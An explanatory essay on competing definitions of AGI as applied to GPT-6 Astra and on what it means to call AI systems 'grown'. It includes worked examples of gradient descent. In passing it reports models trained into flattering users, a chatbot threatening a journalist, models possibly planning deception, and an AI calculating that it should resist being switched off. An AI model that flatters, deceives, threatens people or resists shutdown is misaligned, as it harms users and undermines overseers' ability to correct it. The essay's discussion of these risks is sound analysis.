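Goertzel's objection is that Astra lacks a creative spark. He told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself. This is a demanding standard, since few people could do everything that Goertzel can. The Navier–Stokes proof also makes it hard to argue that AI systems in general can't invent anything. However, mathematicians had posed that problem long before, and a computer could check the answer, so the proof doesn't show that AI systems can choose a worthwhile problem that nobody has stated.

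Halperin looks for signs of AGI in the bond market. He argues that if investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Growth of 10% a year would mean real rates near 10%. Roytburg reports that real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centers, but that Astra's release added very little. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a point around major model releases.

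These figures are evidence that investors don't expect explosive economic growth soon. They are much weaker evidence about what Astra can do, because investors may be wrong and a very capable system could take years to affect growth.

### Verdicts under six definitions

The next table compares Astra with a single adult of average ability and two imaginary systems. The first is a switchboard that passes each request to one of thousands of narrow programs, which are excellent at their own tasks but can't learn. The second is a machine that learns as efficiently as a human child but has just been switched on and knows nothing. Some of the verdicts are judgments about how to read a definition, since nobody has tested every candidate.

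| What the definition requires | GPT-6 Astra | One average adult | Switchboard | Newborn-like learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open-ended range of abilities, without direct training for each | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Learning any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | Not shown | Yes, if "a human" means a typical one | No | Yes, on the same reading |
| Matching the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks, including learning (DeepMind's "Competent" level) | Unsettled, for lack of agreed tasks | Probably not | Arguable, since it can't learn | No |
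| Matching a well-educated adult in ten mental abilities | Probably not | No | Possibly | No |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown | No | Yes, with enough programs | No |
| Making the world economy grow by 10% a year (Nadella's test) | Not so far | No | Possibly | No |

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence and DeepMind's 2026 framework have no row because they produce scores or profiles without a pass mark.

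The average adult fails four of the six definitions. To meet the charter's definition, an average bookkeeper would have to outperform other people at bookkeeping, surgery, welding and most other paid work, which no human could do. That standard is reasonable if the aim is to find out when AI could replace a workforce, because a workforce consists of many people with different skills. But a system that fails it may still have the kind of general intelligence that a person has. There is little evidence on whether Astra meets the charter's definition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that the launch results left out one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economically useful work.

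The adult has a similar problem on DeepMind's scale, because someone who speaks only English would rank below the median translator from Portuguese, Korean or any other language.

Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition of AGI on the well-educated adult. It excludes the average adult because a full score represents mastery of everything on their list, and the average adult may never have learned calculus. Astra would probably fail too, because it can't store new memories in its weights. The definition would class both as "not AGI", although the adult could take a course and Astra would need a new kind of memory.

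With enough programs, the switchboard could outperform people at most existing work even though it understands nothing new, and nothing in the charter requires it to learn. If a country then changed its tax law, an accountant could read the new rules and carry on, but the switchboard's tax program would give wrong answers until somebody rewrote it. The switchboard would remain AGI only as long as its makers kept adapting it, so part of the intelligence would be theirs. It could also pass a test of ten abilities if it had a program for every kind of question the graders used.

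Current AI systems partly resemble the switchboard, since language models can call on other programs to make up for their weaknesses, as Agüera y Arcas points out. The important difference is that a language model can still attempt a task when none of those programs fits.

The newborn-like learner satisfies only the definition about learning. After twenty years of good schooling, it could match a well-educated adult, even if its ability to learn had not improved. Someone worried about what a machine might become would take it seriously on its first day, when an employer would reasonably ignore it.

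Most people would probably expect a definition to count the average adult as generally intelligent and exclude the switchboard, but only the top two in the table do both. Astra also has its best case for being AGI under these two definitions. It satisfies the one about open-ended abilities, and in the ARC games it has closed the measurable gap in learning efficiency. That gives some support to the claim that AGI is here, though Huang and Brockman didn't make this argument.

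### The argument for dropping the term

Fortune reported in March that some computer scientists avoid the term AGI because they consider it undefined and unmeasurable. Others told the magazine that companies like the term because a vague goal makes it easy to announce great progress. A more careful version of the argument against the term is that its definitions conflict and no evidence about AI systems can decide between them, so announcing AGI misleads people.

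*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* takes a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks, and tests it against different definitions of AGI. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper finds that only a definition based on task performance supports the claim. Definitions based on levels of ability, psychological tests or learning efficiency don't support it, and the economic definition can't settle the question without evidence that AI is replacing labor. The author alone chose and scored the definitions, so other people might reach some different verdicts, but the definitions would almost certainly still conflict.

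The paper argues that more evidence wouldn't resolve the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived, because the definitions measure different things. It compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, terms that combine a description with a value judgment. People who agree on every fact about a painting can still disagree about whether it is art. Similarly, when researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early model, critics largely accepted what the model had done but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence.

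Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a mathematical version of the argument. He measures how general a system A is by its expected score on a random task:

G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with the task τ drawn from a distribution μ

Here B is the system's budget of computing power, time and tools, and Π is its score on the task. The distribution μ determines how often each kind of task comes up. The formula can't be evaluated without μ, so Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI is "not false but undefined" if it doesn't specify the tasks.

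He also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI. Suppose a system must succeed at 99% of tasks to qualify, and succeeds at exactly 99%. If one task in a thousand changes from a kind it can do to a kind it can't, its success rate falls to 98.9% and it no longer qualifies. But the system is almost as capable as before, and any pass mark has this effect on borderline cases. A slight change to every task, such as new wording, would be more worrying because the success rate could collapse. Whether that happens to Astra is an empirical question, and essentially the one Marcus raised about robustness.

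Majumdar's most striking result is that no computer program can certify AGI without ever approving a system that isn't AGI or missing one that is. His proof draws on Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can inspect the code of every possible program and always determine correctly whether its behavior has a given property. (Properties that all programs have, or none, are exceptions.)

This gives little reason to drop the term. Similar limits apply to far less contested properties, such as whether a program always adds correctly, and programmers still verify or test particular programs. The difficulty in testing for AGI is getting researchers to agree on a distribution of tasks. If they did, they could test a system on 1,000 tasks drawn at random, and the measured success rate would usually be within about three percentage points of the true one.

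### A vague destination

A defender of the term can reply that "AGI" may be clear enough to describe a distant goal, even if its vagueness becomes a problem as systems get closer to it. Similarly, travelers heading for London don't need to know exactly where the city begins, at least until they reach the suburbs.

The reply answers the objection that the definitions conflict fairly well. Deep Blue fails all six definitions in the table. A machine that learned faster than anyone, remembered everything and did every job better than the best human would satisfy the first five, and it would probably satisfy the growth test once companies used it. When AI was far from all of these standards, Goertzel and his colleagues could work toward AGI without settling what it was. The current disagreement about Astra suggests that AI is now close enough to these standards for the differences between them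 to matter.

But the switchboard and the newborn-like learner show that progress toward one definition of AGI isn't always progress toward the others. A developer could get very close to satisfying the charter and hardly any closer to human-like learning. AGI has made sense as a shared goal in practice because companies have been advancing on most of the definitions at the same time. If progress on one of them stalled, "closer to AGI" would become ambiguous even while AGI was still far off.

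The reply is weaker against the point about evidence. No experiment can show which definition is correct, just as no medical test can show the day someone becomes middle-aged. People still use "middle-aged" because clear cases are common and the exact day matters little. Once a definition is chosen, evidence can also settle whether AGI has arrived, or at least narrow the question, as Astra's results on the ARC games did.

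Much has depended on exactly when AGI arrives, including, until recently, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Vagueness does harm in such cases because interested parties can choose the definition that suits them. It also harms public understanding. Siegler worries that declaring AGI at a product launch wrongly suggests the whole world will change overnight.

There is a strong case for no longer using the term to classify particular models, because a listener learns less from "Astra is AGI" than from almost any of Astra's test results. The case for dropping it is weak when AGI names a research goal, or a future in which machines can do nearly all mental work. Abolishing the word might not help much. Altman says that people at OpenAI now prefer to talk about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence", but companies would have the same reasons to exaggerate their progress in those terms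 too.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, who checks it and who may revise it. Huang's declaration does badly by these standards because he gave no definition, his company profits from the verdict, and he named nobody to check it. ARC Prize does better because it published its definition and results, and declined to call Astra AGI even though it had beaten ARC Prize's test.

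## What it means to say that AI systems are grown

OpenAI had no complete list of GPT-6 Astra's abilities before testing it, which is one reason developers say AI systems are grown rather than built. The phrase is a comparison, not a technical term, and people use it to make several different claims. All of these claims start from how a model gets its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior.

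### From random numbers to a language model

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because anyone can download its 405 billion weights. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain how it works in *A Full Description of an LLM*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

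Engineers begin with the architecture, the fixed arrangement of calculations that will turn an input into an output. Llama breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 128,256. It turns each token into a list of 16,384 numbers and revises the lists in 126 successive layers. Each layer begins with an "attention" step, which brings in information from earlier tokens. For the word "right", that information might show whether the preceding text is about directions or beliefs. The layer scores how relevant each earlier token is and draws more heavily on those with higher scores. In a small example from the supplement, two tokens score 3 and 1. Raising 2 to those powers gives 8 and 2, so 80% of the new information comes from the first token and 20% from the second. Another step then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model gives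 every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

The architecture fixes how many weights there are and where they enter the calculation, but not their values. Engineers initially set the weights to random numbers, so an untrained Llama gives every token roughly the same chance of coming next and produces gibberish.

Training requires data, in this case about 15.6 trillion tokens of text, and a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. The usual loss for a language model is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives all 128,256 tokens equal probability, the loss is about 11.8. It falls to 0.69 when the model gives the correct token a 50% chance, and it would be 0 if the model were always certain and right. An automatic rule called gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction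 that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch of text.

### Training one weight by hand

Gradient descent is easiest to follow in a model with a single weight, w, which predicts w times its input x. Suppose the input is 2, the correct answer is 6 and w starts at 1. The model predicts 2, so it is off by 4 and the squared error, which serves as the loss, is 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases:

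gradient = 2x(wx − 6) = 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16

The gradient is negative, so increasing w would lower the loss. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small step size and subtracts the result from the weight. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8.

| Steps taken | w | Prediction | Squared error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.76 | −9.6 |
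| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 | −5.76 |
| 3 | 2.568 | 5.136 | 0.75 | −3.46 |
| 10 | 2.988 | 5.976 | 0.0006 | −0.10 |

Each step removes 40% of the remaining distance, so w approaches 3. Nobody wrote that value into the model, but anyone could have predicted it by dividing the target, 6, by the input, 2.

With a step size of 0.3, the first step would take w from 1 to 5.8 and raise the error to 31.36, and every further step would raise it more.

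### What changes with billions of weights

In Llama, the gradient is a list of 405 billion numbers, each describing how the loss changes when one weight moves slightly and the others stay the same. Computers calculate the list by working backward through the layers. The rule for changing each weight is essentially the one in the example, but here nobody can find the result by division.

There is also no longer a single right answer. Suppose the small model predicts (w₁ + w₂) times x, with the same input and target. Any two weights that add up to 3 fit the target. If they start at 1 and 0, gradient descent takes them toward 2 and 1, and if they start at 0 and 1, it takes them toward 1 and 2. The two trained models give the same output for every input, but someone who looked only at w₁ would find a different number in each and couldn't tell what either model does.

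The weights also have to suit all of the data at once. Llama uses most of its weights for every token, so many of the weights that help it continue a recipe also help it continue a computer program. Each batch of text adjusts them in a somewhat different direction, so their final values are a compromise.

### Pretraining and post-training

Learning to predict text is called pretraining, and for Llama it took about 38 septillion calculations (38 followed by 24 zeros). The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore keep adjusting the same weights in a stage called post-training. *Llama 3.1*, a page of technical notes on the model, lists three methods Meta used. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. In rejection sampling, the model produces several answers to a question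 and developers train it on the best ones. Direct preference optimization makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the other.

Many newer models also train on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones, as Soares explains in Mounk's interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. Pretraining probably still matters a great deal for how a model behaves. Amodei writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that models pick up a vast range of humanlike "personas" in pretraining. On this view, post-training mostly selects among them and does less to give the model a new goal.

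| | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | People choose it | 15.6 trillion tokens of text for Llama |
| Objective | People choose it | Give the actual next token a higher probability |
| Architecture | People choose it | 126 layers with 405 billion weights |
| Feedback | People give it or decide how to automate it | Which of two answers is better |
| Written principles | People write them | Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models |
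| Weights | Training produces them | The 16,384 numbers for the word "right" |
| Internal procedures | Training produces them | Recognizing a car by windows above and wheels below |
| The exact set of abilities | Training produces it | Which mathematics problems the model can solve |

Some of the choices are very detailed. The constitution, for example, runs to about 23,000 words, according to UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence*. Others had to be made in bulk, such as Meta's choice of training text for Llama, which would take nearly 119,000 years to read at 250 tokens a minute.

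"Grown" can wrongly suggest that a model gets bigger during training. People fix the structure of an ordinary language model beforehand, and training changes only the values of its weights, so Llama had as many weights before training as afterward. *SoftModel* (2026) describes an unusual kind of network that does get bigger, by developing smaller networks inside its nodes where its experience makes them necessary.

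### Who says it, and what they conclude

Long before it became common to describe AI systems as grown, Turing (1950) remarked that the teacher of his "child machine" would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He contrasted this with ordinary computing, in which people aimed to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He used the point to argue against the view that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. He still thought the teacher could predict the machine's behavior to some extent, especially late in its education and if the child machine had a well-tried design.

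The description of AI systems as "grown" owes a lot to Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies how neural networks work inside. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) compares a neural network with ordinary software. Programmers start with goals and write source code, which a computer translates into a binary, the instructions that the machine runs. For a neural network, training goes straight from the objective to the weights, which correspond to the binary, and nobody writes anything like source code. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Olah said of neural networks that "we don't make them, we grow them". He compared the architecture to a scaffold and the objective to the light that a plant grows toward. He draws a mainly methodological conclusion, that researchers should study a trained network much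 as biologists study an organism, without assuming what they will find.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Olah with the idea. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he compares training to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species, water, sunlight and trellis but not the exact shape. He concludes that developers can't meaningfully predict harmful behavior they never intended, so they struggle to rule it out. It is also hard to prove that the danger exists, because nobody can look inside a model and catch it planning a deception. He proposes more research on interpretability, the study of how trained models produce their behavior. In the later essay, he uses the metaphor again to explain why training can go wrong in many ways, but he rejects the argument that AI will inevitably seek power.

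Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. *Grown, Not Crafted*, the online companion to the second chapter of their September 2025 book, contrasts AI with handcrafted software. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, another of the book's web pages, they argue that engineers who don't understand what they are growing have far less ability to shape its behavior. The readable code that engineers write is for the machinery that adjusts the weights, so an expert can know a great deal about how to grow an AI system and very little about how the grown system works. Some experts take offense at the claim that nobody understands AI, partly because they think it refers to the growing process.

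Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that training favors whatever scores well, which may not be what the developers wanted. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also from the book's website, gives flattery as an example. Developers wanted models to be helpful, but training often rewarded them for flattering the user. From such cases and a comparison with evolution, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superhuman AI would almost certainly have aims incompatible with human welfare. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives one of their comparisons. Evolution favored ancestors who sought energy-rich food, but it produced a taste for sweetness, and people now satisfy that taste with sucralose, which has no calories. The flattery case is good evidence that developers don't always get what they intend, but much weaker evidence that they would fail disastrously with a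 more powerful system.

Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, called AI "more akin to something grown than something made" in a speech the following month, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He said that what emerges is too complex for anyone to have designed. He concluded that people should be somewhat afraid of it, and that the public should force AI companies to share what they know about problems such as misaligned systems or lost jobs.

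By May 2026, Pope Leo XIV had used the idea in an encyclical. In a passage reproduced in National Herald's *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, he calls AI systems more "cultivated" than "built" and warns that even their designers have only a limited understanding of how they work.

Olah, Amodei and Clark work at the same company, and Amodei got the phrase from Olah, so their agreement carries less weight than it would if they had reached it independently. But Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop the race that Anthropic is part of, give much the same account of training. They disagree with Amodei about what follows from it. Amodei thinks catastrophe is avoidable, while Soares thinks it is the most likely outcome. The same description of training can't by itself support both views, so each must depend on further assumptions.

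### Four claims in one phrase

"Grown, not built" can mean any of the following:

- Origin: people don't write the weights, because an automatic process sets them.
- Abilities: no specification lists what the system will be able to do.
- Opacity: nobody can find out how the system works simply by reading its weights.
- Steering: the makers act on the system through its training, not by rewriting its internal procedures.

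All four are broadly true of today's large language models, so it is easy to treat them as one claim. Soares reasonably does this when he tells Mounk that if a chatbot threatens a journalist, nobody can fix it by finding the line of code where someone set "threaten reporters" to "true". Programmers could fix the Y2K bug because people had written the two-digit years, other people could read them, and anyone who found them could change them. Each of these advantages could be present or absent regardless of the others.

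The model with one weight is grown in origin, since gradient descent set w. But it isn't opaque, because anyone who sees that w is 3 knows that the model triples its input. Its maker specified its only ability in advance and could change it by typing in another number. A spam filter with a million weights is a more realistic example. Training sets its weights, which may be very hard to interpret, but its makers decided beforehand that it would only sort email.

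A system that a person wrote can also have abilities that nobody specified. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a few handwritten rules determine which squares of a grid are on or off at each step. None of the rules describes gliders, which are small patterns that move across the grid. People discovered gliders by running the game.

A program doesn't have to be grown to be opaque, either. If a company loses an old program's source code and keeps only the binary, people may no longer be able to follow the program, even though people wrote every part of it. Olah thinks that understanding a real neural network is probably harder than reconstructing the workings of Linux's core from its binary, which suggests a difference of degree. That difference can be large, though. Soares timed himself reading out the first 32 of Llama's 16,384 numbers for the word "right". It took just over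 two minutes, so the whole list would take more than 17 hours, and he didn't expect it to teach him anything about what the word means to Llama.

Researchers have come to better understand parts of some grown networks. Olah and his colleagues studied the parts of an image-recognition network that detect curves, and understood them well enough to write a replacement by hand. The replacement did the same job but was built rather than grown, while the rest of the network still came from training.

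A system can also be unpredictable to someone who sees only its behavior, even if its designer knows its rules. Turing wrote a small program that answered one sixteen-digit number with another, and defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next ones. He knew exactly how the program worked, whereas the teacher of his child machine could predict its behavior to some extent but had little idea of what went on inside it.

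Developers can steer a model by changing its internals directly, even when training produced its weights. To make Golden Gate Claude, a version of one of Anthropic's models, researchers found an internal pattern that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and strengthened it without retraining the model. Amodei recalls that it then brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. By contrast, a breeder who understood every gene in a wheat plant but had no tool for editing them would still have to shape the crop by choosing which plants to cross.

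Later discoveries can't change how a model's weights were produced, but how well researchers can understand and steer the model depends on their tools. If they learned to find and edit the cause of any behavior in a model, the model would still have been grown, but Soares's comparison with the Y2K bug would be much weaker.

### Evolved, random, autonomous and alive

Growing a model is different from evolving one. In natural selection, members of a population vary at random, and the traits of those that leave more offspring become more common. An evolutionary method for the one-weight model would try values such as 0.9 and 1.1 and keep the better one. Gradient descent calculates which way to change the weight, and it normally trains one model instead of selecting among many.

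The engineers' own work can look more like evolution. Turing compared changes to the design of his child machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected this to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a remedy. But engineers don't always know the cause. Researchers found one of the formulas in Llama's layers by training networks with many variants and comparing the results. They offered no explanation in their paper and attributed the success to "divine benevolence".

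Trained models aren't random either, even though their weights start that way. Olah says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that curve detectors turn up in every image-recognition network, and that similar detectors exist in monkeys. Other researchers found a type of detector in rodents after his team had found it in artificial networks. His explanation, which he calls speculative, is that some ways of dividing up the world are so useful that very different systems arrive at them. Similarly, the model with two weights could end up with 2 and 1 or 1 and 2, but either way they added up to 3.

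A model doesn't grow by itself, either. In *“Obvious” Insights Take Time*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that a programmer who tried gradient descent after reading about it would probably soon hit an error, such as a crash caused by the numbers in one of the weights. The step size of 0.3 shows how easily this can happen. They add that some of the insights that made training work took decades to find, even though they look simple in hindsight. "Autonomous" can also mean that a finished system acts without supervision, but growing a system doesn't guarantee that. The spam filter, for example, does nothing until an email arrives.

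Training an AI system differs from biological growth, although the word "grown" can suggest that the system is alive. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) explains that an embryo builds its own body and maintains it through metabolism, whereas training changes patterns of information on existing hardware. The paper concludes that an organism's drive to survive is part of what it is, while an AI system's goals come from outside, so any concern with its own survival is only a calculation. Even if that is right, such a calculation could still lead a system to resist being switched off.

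Clark calls AI systems "true creatures", but says that his argument doesn't depend on whether they are self-aware. He is frightened because people can neither fully explain nor predict the very complex processes inside them, which could be true of a system that is not alive.

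## Whether "grown" is the right description

The distinction between things that grow and things that people make is much older than AI. Aristotle based it on whether a thing changes by itself, and by that standard a language model is not grown. It does count as grown under the economist Friedrich Hayek's version, which depends on how much of the result the makers determine.

### Aristotle's bed and Hayek's gardener

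In *Physics*, Aristotle says that animals, plants and simple bodies such as earth and fire exist "by nature" because each has its own source of movement and rest. A bed or a coat has no such source. A wooden bed can fall or rot, but it does so because it is wood, not because it is a bed.

The thinker Antiphon imagined planting a bed. If the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would become wood, not another bed. He concluded that the wood was the bed's real nature and its shape was incidental. Aristotle agreed that the bed's shape came from a carpenter, but he thought the form of a natural thing had a better claim than its matter to be its nature, since "man is born from man, but not bed from bed".

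A trained model, like Aristotle's bed, has no inner source of change. Its weights are a file, and a file left on a disk stays as it is. The weights do change during training, but a separate program calculates each change, and people start and stop that program. Developers sometimes train a model on its own best answers, which looks more like an inner source of change. This case resembles Aristotle's example of a doctor who cures himself. The doctor is both healer and patient only by coincidence, since another doctor could have treated him, just as developers could have used another model's answers.

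In *Kinds of Order in Society*, Hayek points out that nobody could make a crystal by placing its molecules one at a time, but people can create the conditions in which one forms. They can't choose the position of each molecule, or even the size of the crystals. Similarly, people can predict the general pattern that iron filings will make above a magnet, but not the exact position of each filing. Hayek thought languages and markets formed in much the same way, through the actions of many people who had no such result in mind. This indirect method can produce far more complex things than people could assemble piece by piece, but it gives them less control over the details. According to Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2015), he ended his 1974 Nobel lecture by advising reformers to work as a gardener does with plants, not as a craftsman does.

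Hayek thought an order could be spontaneous even if people had deliberately written some of the rules behind it, such as laws. Training fits this description because engineers write the rule that adjusts the weights but don't choose the value of each weight.

Cato Unbound's *Making Sense of Hayek on Spontaneous Order* (2009) recounts the objection that every spontaneous order also contains constructed elements, so the difference between spontaneous and constructed depends on one's point of view. This is a good reason not to classify whole systems as either grown or built, but it is less of a problem for particular features. For example, engineers chose to give Llama 126 layers, while its weights came from training.

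### Six hard cases

The four claims behind "grown" (origin, abilities, opacity and steering) can also apply to other things. The table shows which claims hold for each of six cases and whether the case passes Aristotle's test. A "yes" under abilities means that no specification lists what the thing can do. Some of the answers are debatable.

| | Own source of change | Origin | Abilities | Opacity | Steering |
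|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourdough starter | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Pedigree dog | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| City | Yes, through its residents | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| NASA antenna designed by an evolutionary algorithm | No | Yes | No | No | Mostly |
| Compiled program | No | Only on a literal reading | No | Yes, without the source code | No |
| Language model | No | Yes | Yes | Largely | Largely |

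A baker feeds a sourdough starter and keeps it warm, and the microbes multiply on their own. But the baker knows what the starter is for and expects it only to raise and flavor bread.

The constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models is more like a dog breed standard than a blueprint. A breed standard is a kind of specification. It describes how the dogs should look and behave, and judges compare each dog with it, but it doesn't explain how to produce those results. A particular dog may also learn tricks that the standard doesn't mention.

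People design a city's individual buildings, but usually nobody designs the whole city. No drawing shows which neighborhood will become fashionable in the way that an engineer's drawings show how a bridge is built. Planners can change the conditions through zoning or intervene directly by demolishing a street.

NASA engineers obtained the antenna from a program that generated many shapes, scored them and varied the best ones. Nobody drew the final shape, but the engineers had specified what the antenna had to do, so they could check it against those requirements. The antenna is also simple enough that they could calculate how it would behave, even if they would never have thought of that shape.

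The claim that AI systems are grown has to mean more than that no person wrote their instructions directly. Ordinary software's machine instructions are also written by a program, called a compiler, but the compiler only translates source code that already sets out how to do the job step by step. Training is automatic too, but it starts from a measure of success and finds a procedure that scores well, so the procedure itself comes from training.

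The language model fits the four claims better than the sourdough or the dog, but it lacks the inner source of change that makes those two grow. So "grown" is a good description if it means that developers work like Hayek's gardener, but not if it means that models develop by themselves.

### Objections to the word

Training is precise engineering, so comparing it to gardening may seem unfair to the engineers. *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, by the cognitive scientist Sean Trott, lists what people know about training: the task the model is learning, how each error changes the weights and, for open models, the final weights and every calculation that uses them. A reviewer of one of Trott's papers thought further research on how these models handle word meanings was unnecessary because people already knew more or less how the models worked.

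Trott replies with an imaginary machine made of cogs and levers. Its builders train it to give off certain patterns of exhaust fumes in response to different inputs, and are surprised to find that it has also learned to drive. They can see every cog, but they don't know why training on fumes produced driving or which cogs control it. Engineers can design a training process precisely and still not understand its result in this way. "Grown" can still describe such a process, just as it describes tomatoes raised in a computer-controlled greenhouse.

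In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Emily Bender (2026), a linguist at the University of Washington, calls it "quite suspect" when people who promote language models describe the source of the models' capabilities as mysterious. She argues that the capabilities are themselves extrapolated from limited benchmarks, and that a system producing likely next words may only appear to reason. This is a good reason to be careful with words like "reasoning", but it doesn't explain away everything that models do. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is correct whatever we call the process that found it, and nobody had given the model a procedure for finding it.

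"Grown" can describe how a model came about, which answers a different objection, that a finished model doesn't grow because its weights stay fixed while people use it. The cotton in a shirt was grown, though it no longer grows. The fixed weights are still a reason not to expect a model to mature with experience as a child does.

The most serious objection is that "AI is grown" doesn't mention who grows it, which can obscure who is responsible. Bender doesn't discuss the word "grown", but she describes how companies make the human work behind AI hard to see. She cites an estimate that data work takes about 80% of the effort of creating a machine-learning product, and says that the people who do it typically earn very little. She also lists the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's four reasons why it is hard to hold anyone accountable for software: many people contribute to it, licenses deny liability,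 users accept bugs as normal, and people tend to blame the computer. A company that describes its AI as grown could also excuse itself by saying that nobody designed the behavior that caused the harm. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) similarly criticizes sentences that treat an AI system as the one acting.

But growing something doesn't excuse the grower. A farmer who sells contaminated lettuce is responsible for it even though he didn't design the lettuce. Trott points out that "grow" can also take a human subject, as in "people grow plants", so the metaphor can include the people who made ChatGPT. A speaker can avoid much of the problem by naming the developer, as in "OpenAI trained Astra". If anything, developers who have less control over the details of a system have more reason to test it before they sell it.

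The word "grown" may also make AI sound natural or inevitable, and Bender says that people often sell AI as inevitable. But people choose to plant crops, and not everyone who calls AI grown accepts it as inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word and want to stop companies from growing more powerful versions.

How much a metaphor affects policy is partly an empirical question. LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* discusses a 2011 study that described crime to some people as a "beast" and to others as a "virus". Those who read "virus" put more emphasis on policies like those used in public health, but a majority of both groups still preferred law and order. Describing AI systems as "grown" could have a similarly modest effect.

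Describing AI as "grown" might even be useful to regulators. LawAI notes that calling AI a "product" suggests using product-safety law, which may not address risks that arise during development. "Grown" draws attention to that stage. LawAI lists 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien and a weapon, and suggests that analogies are more or less suitable for a purpose rather than right or wrong.

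Making Science Public's *Sandboxes and moats* (2026) argues that AI metaphors are harder to replace than those in genetics because AI does not yet have more literal descriptions to use instead. A geneticist who calls a codon a three-letter word, for example, can also explain that it is three units of DNA that code for an amino acid.

Trott has mixed feelings about the "grown" metaphor because it doesn't explain what people fail to understand. Trott suggests saying instead that engineers know what they train models to do and how they train them, but don't always know why or how the models end up doing other things. This covers two of the four claims, abilities and opacity, without the metaphor. Trott plans to use this description in the future, and it is probably the better choice where there is room for a full sentence.

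### Ghosts instead of animals

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, writes that the industry is not "evolving/growing animals" but "summoning ghosts", in a passage reproduced in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026).

In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) gives the example of a newborn zebra, which can run around and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It could not learn this from scratch in that time, so evolution must have supplied most of the ability. AI developers can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate documents that people wrote, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He describes the resulting models as imperfect replicas of humanity that humanity has "thoroughly engineered". People wrote the text for pretraining, selected the examples for fine-tuning and adjusted the mixture of tasks for later training.

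The image of a ghost helps explain why a model can sound human without a body or a childhood. But Karpathy's argument is about animals and doesn't contradict any of the four claims, so someone could accept all of it and still say that developers grow models. For anyone who shares Bender's concern, "summoning" is a worse word than "growing" because it suggests that the ghost already existed and the developers merely called it.

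Growth may describe the brain better than Karpathy's zebra suggests. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel pointed out that three gigabytes of human DNA can't specify every connection in a brain, so the brain has to grow. He suggested that evolution mainly provides a way of learning, whereas pretraining provides knowledge. Karpathy accepted that some compression of this kind takes place, but thinks pretraining provides both knowledge and a way of learning. Training a model is somewhat similar to growing a brain. Llama's weights fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and no engineer had to write any of them down. An important difference is that DNA is part of the growing animal, while the training program is not part of the finished model.

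### Cyc and the attempt to build common sense

People who want a system whose abilities they can list could try to build one by hand. The best-known attempt is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down the common sense that people rely on but rarely state. Lenat (1995) gives examples such as "You have to be awake to eat" and the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table.

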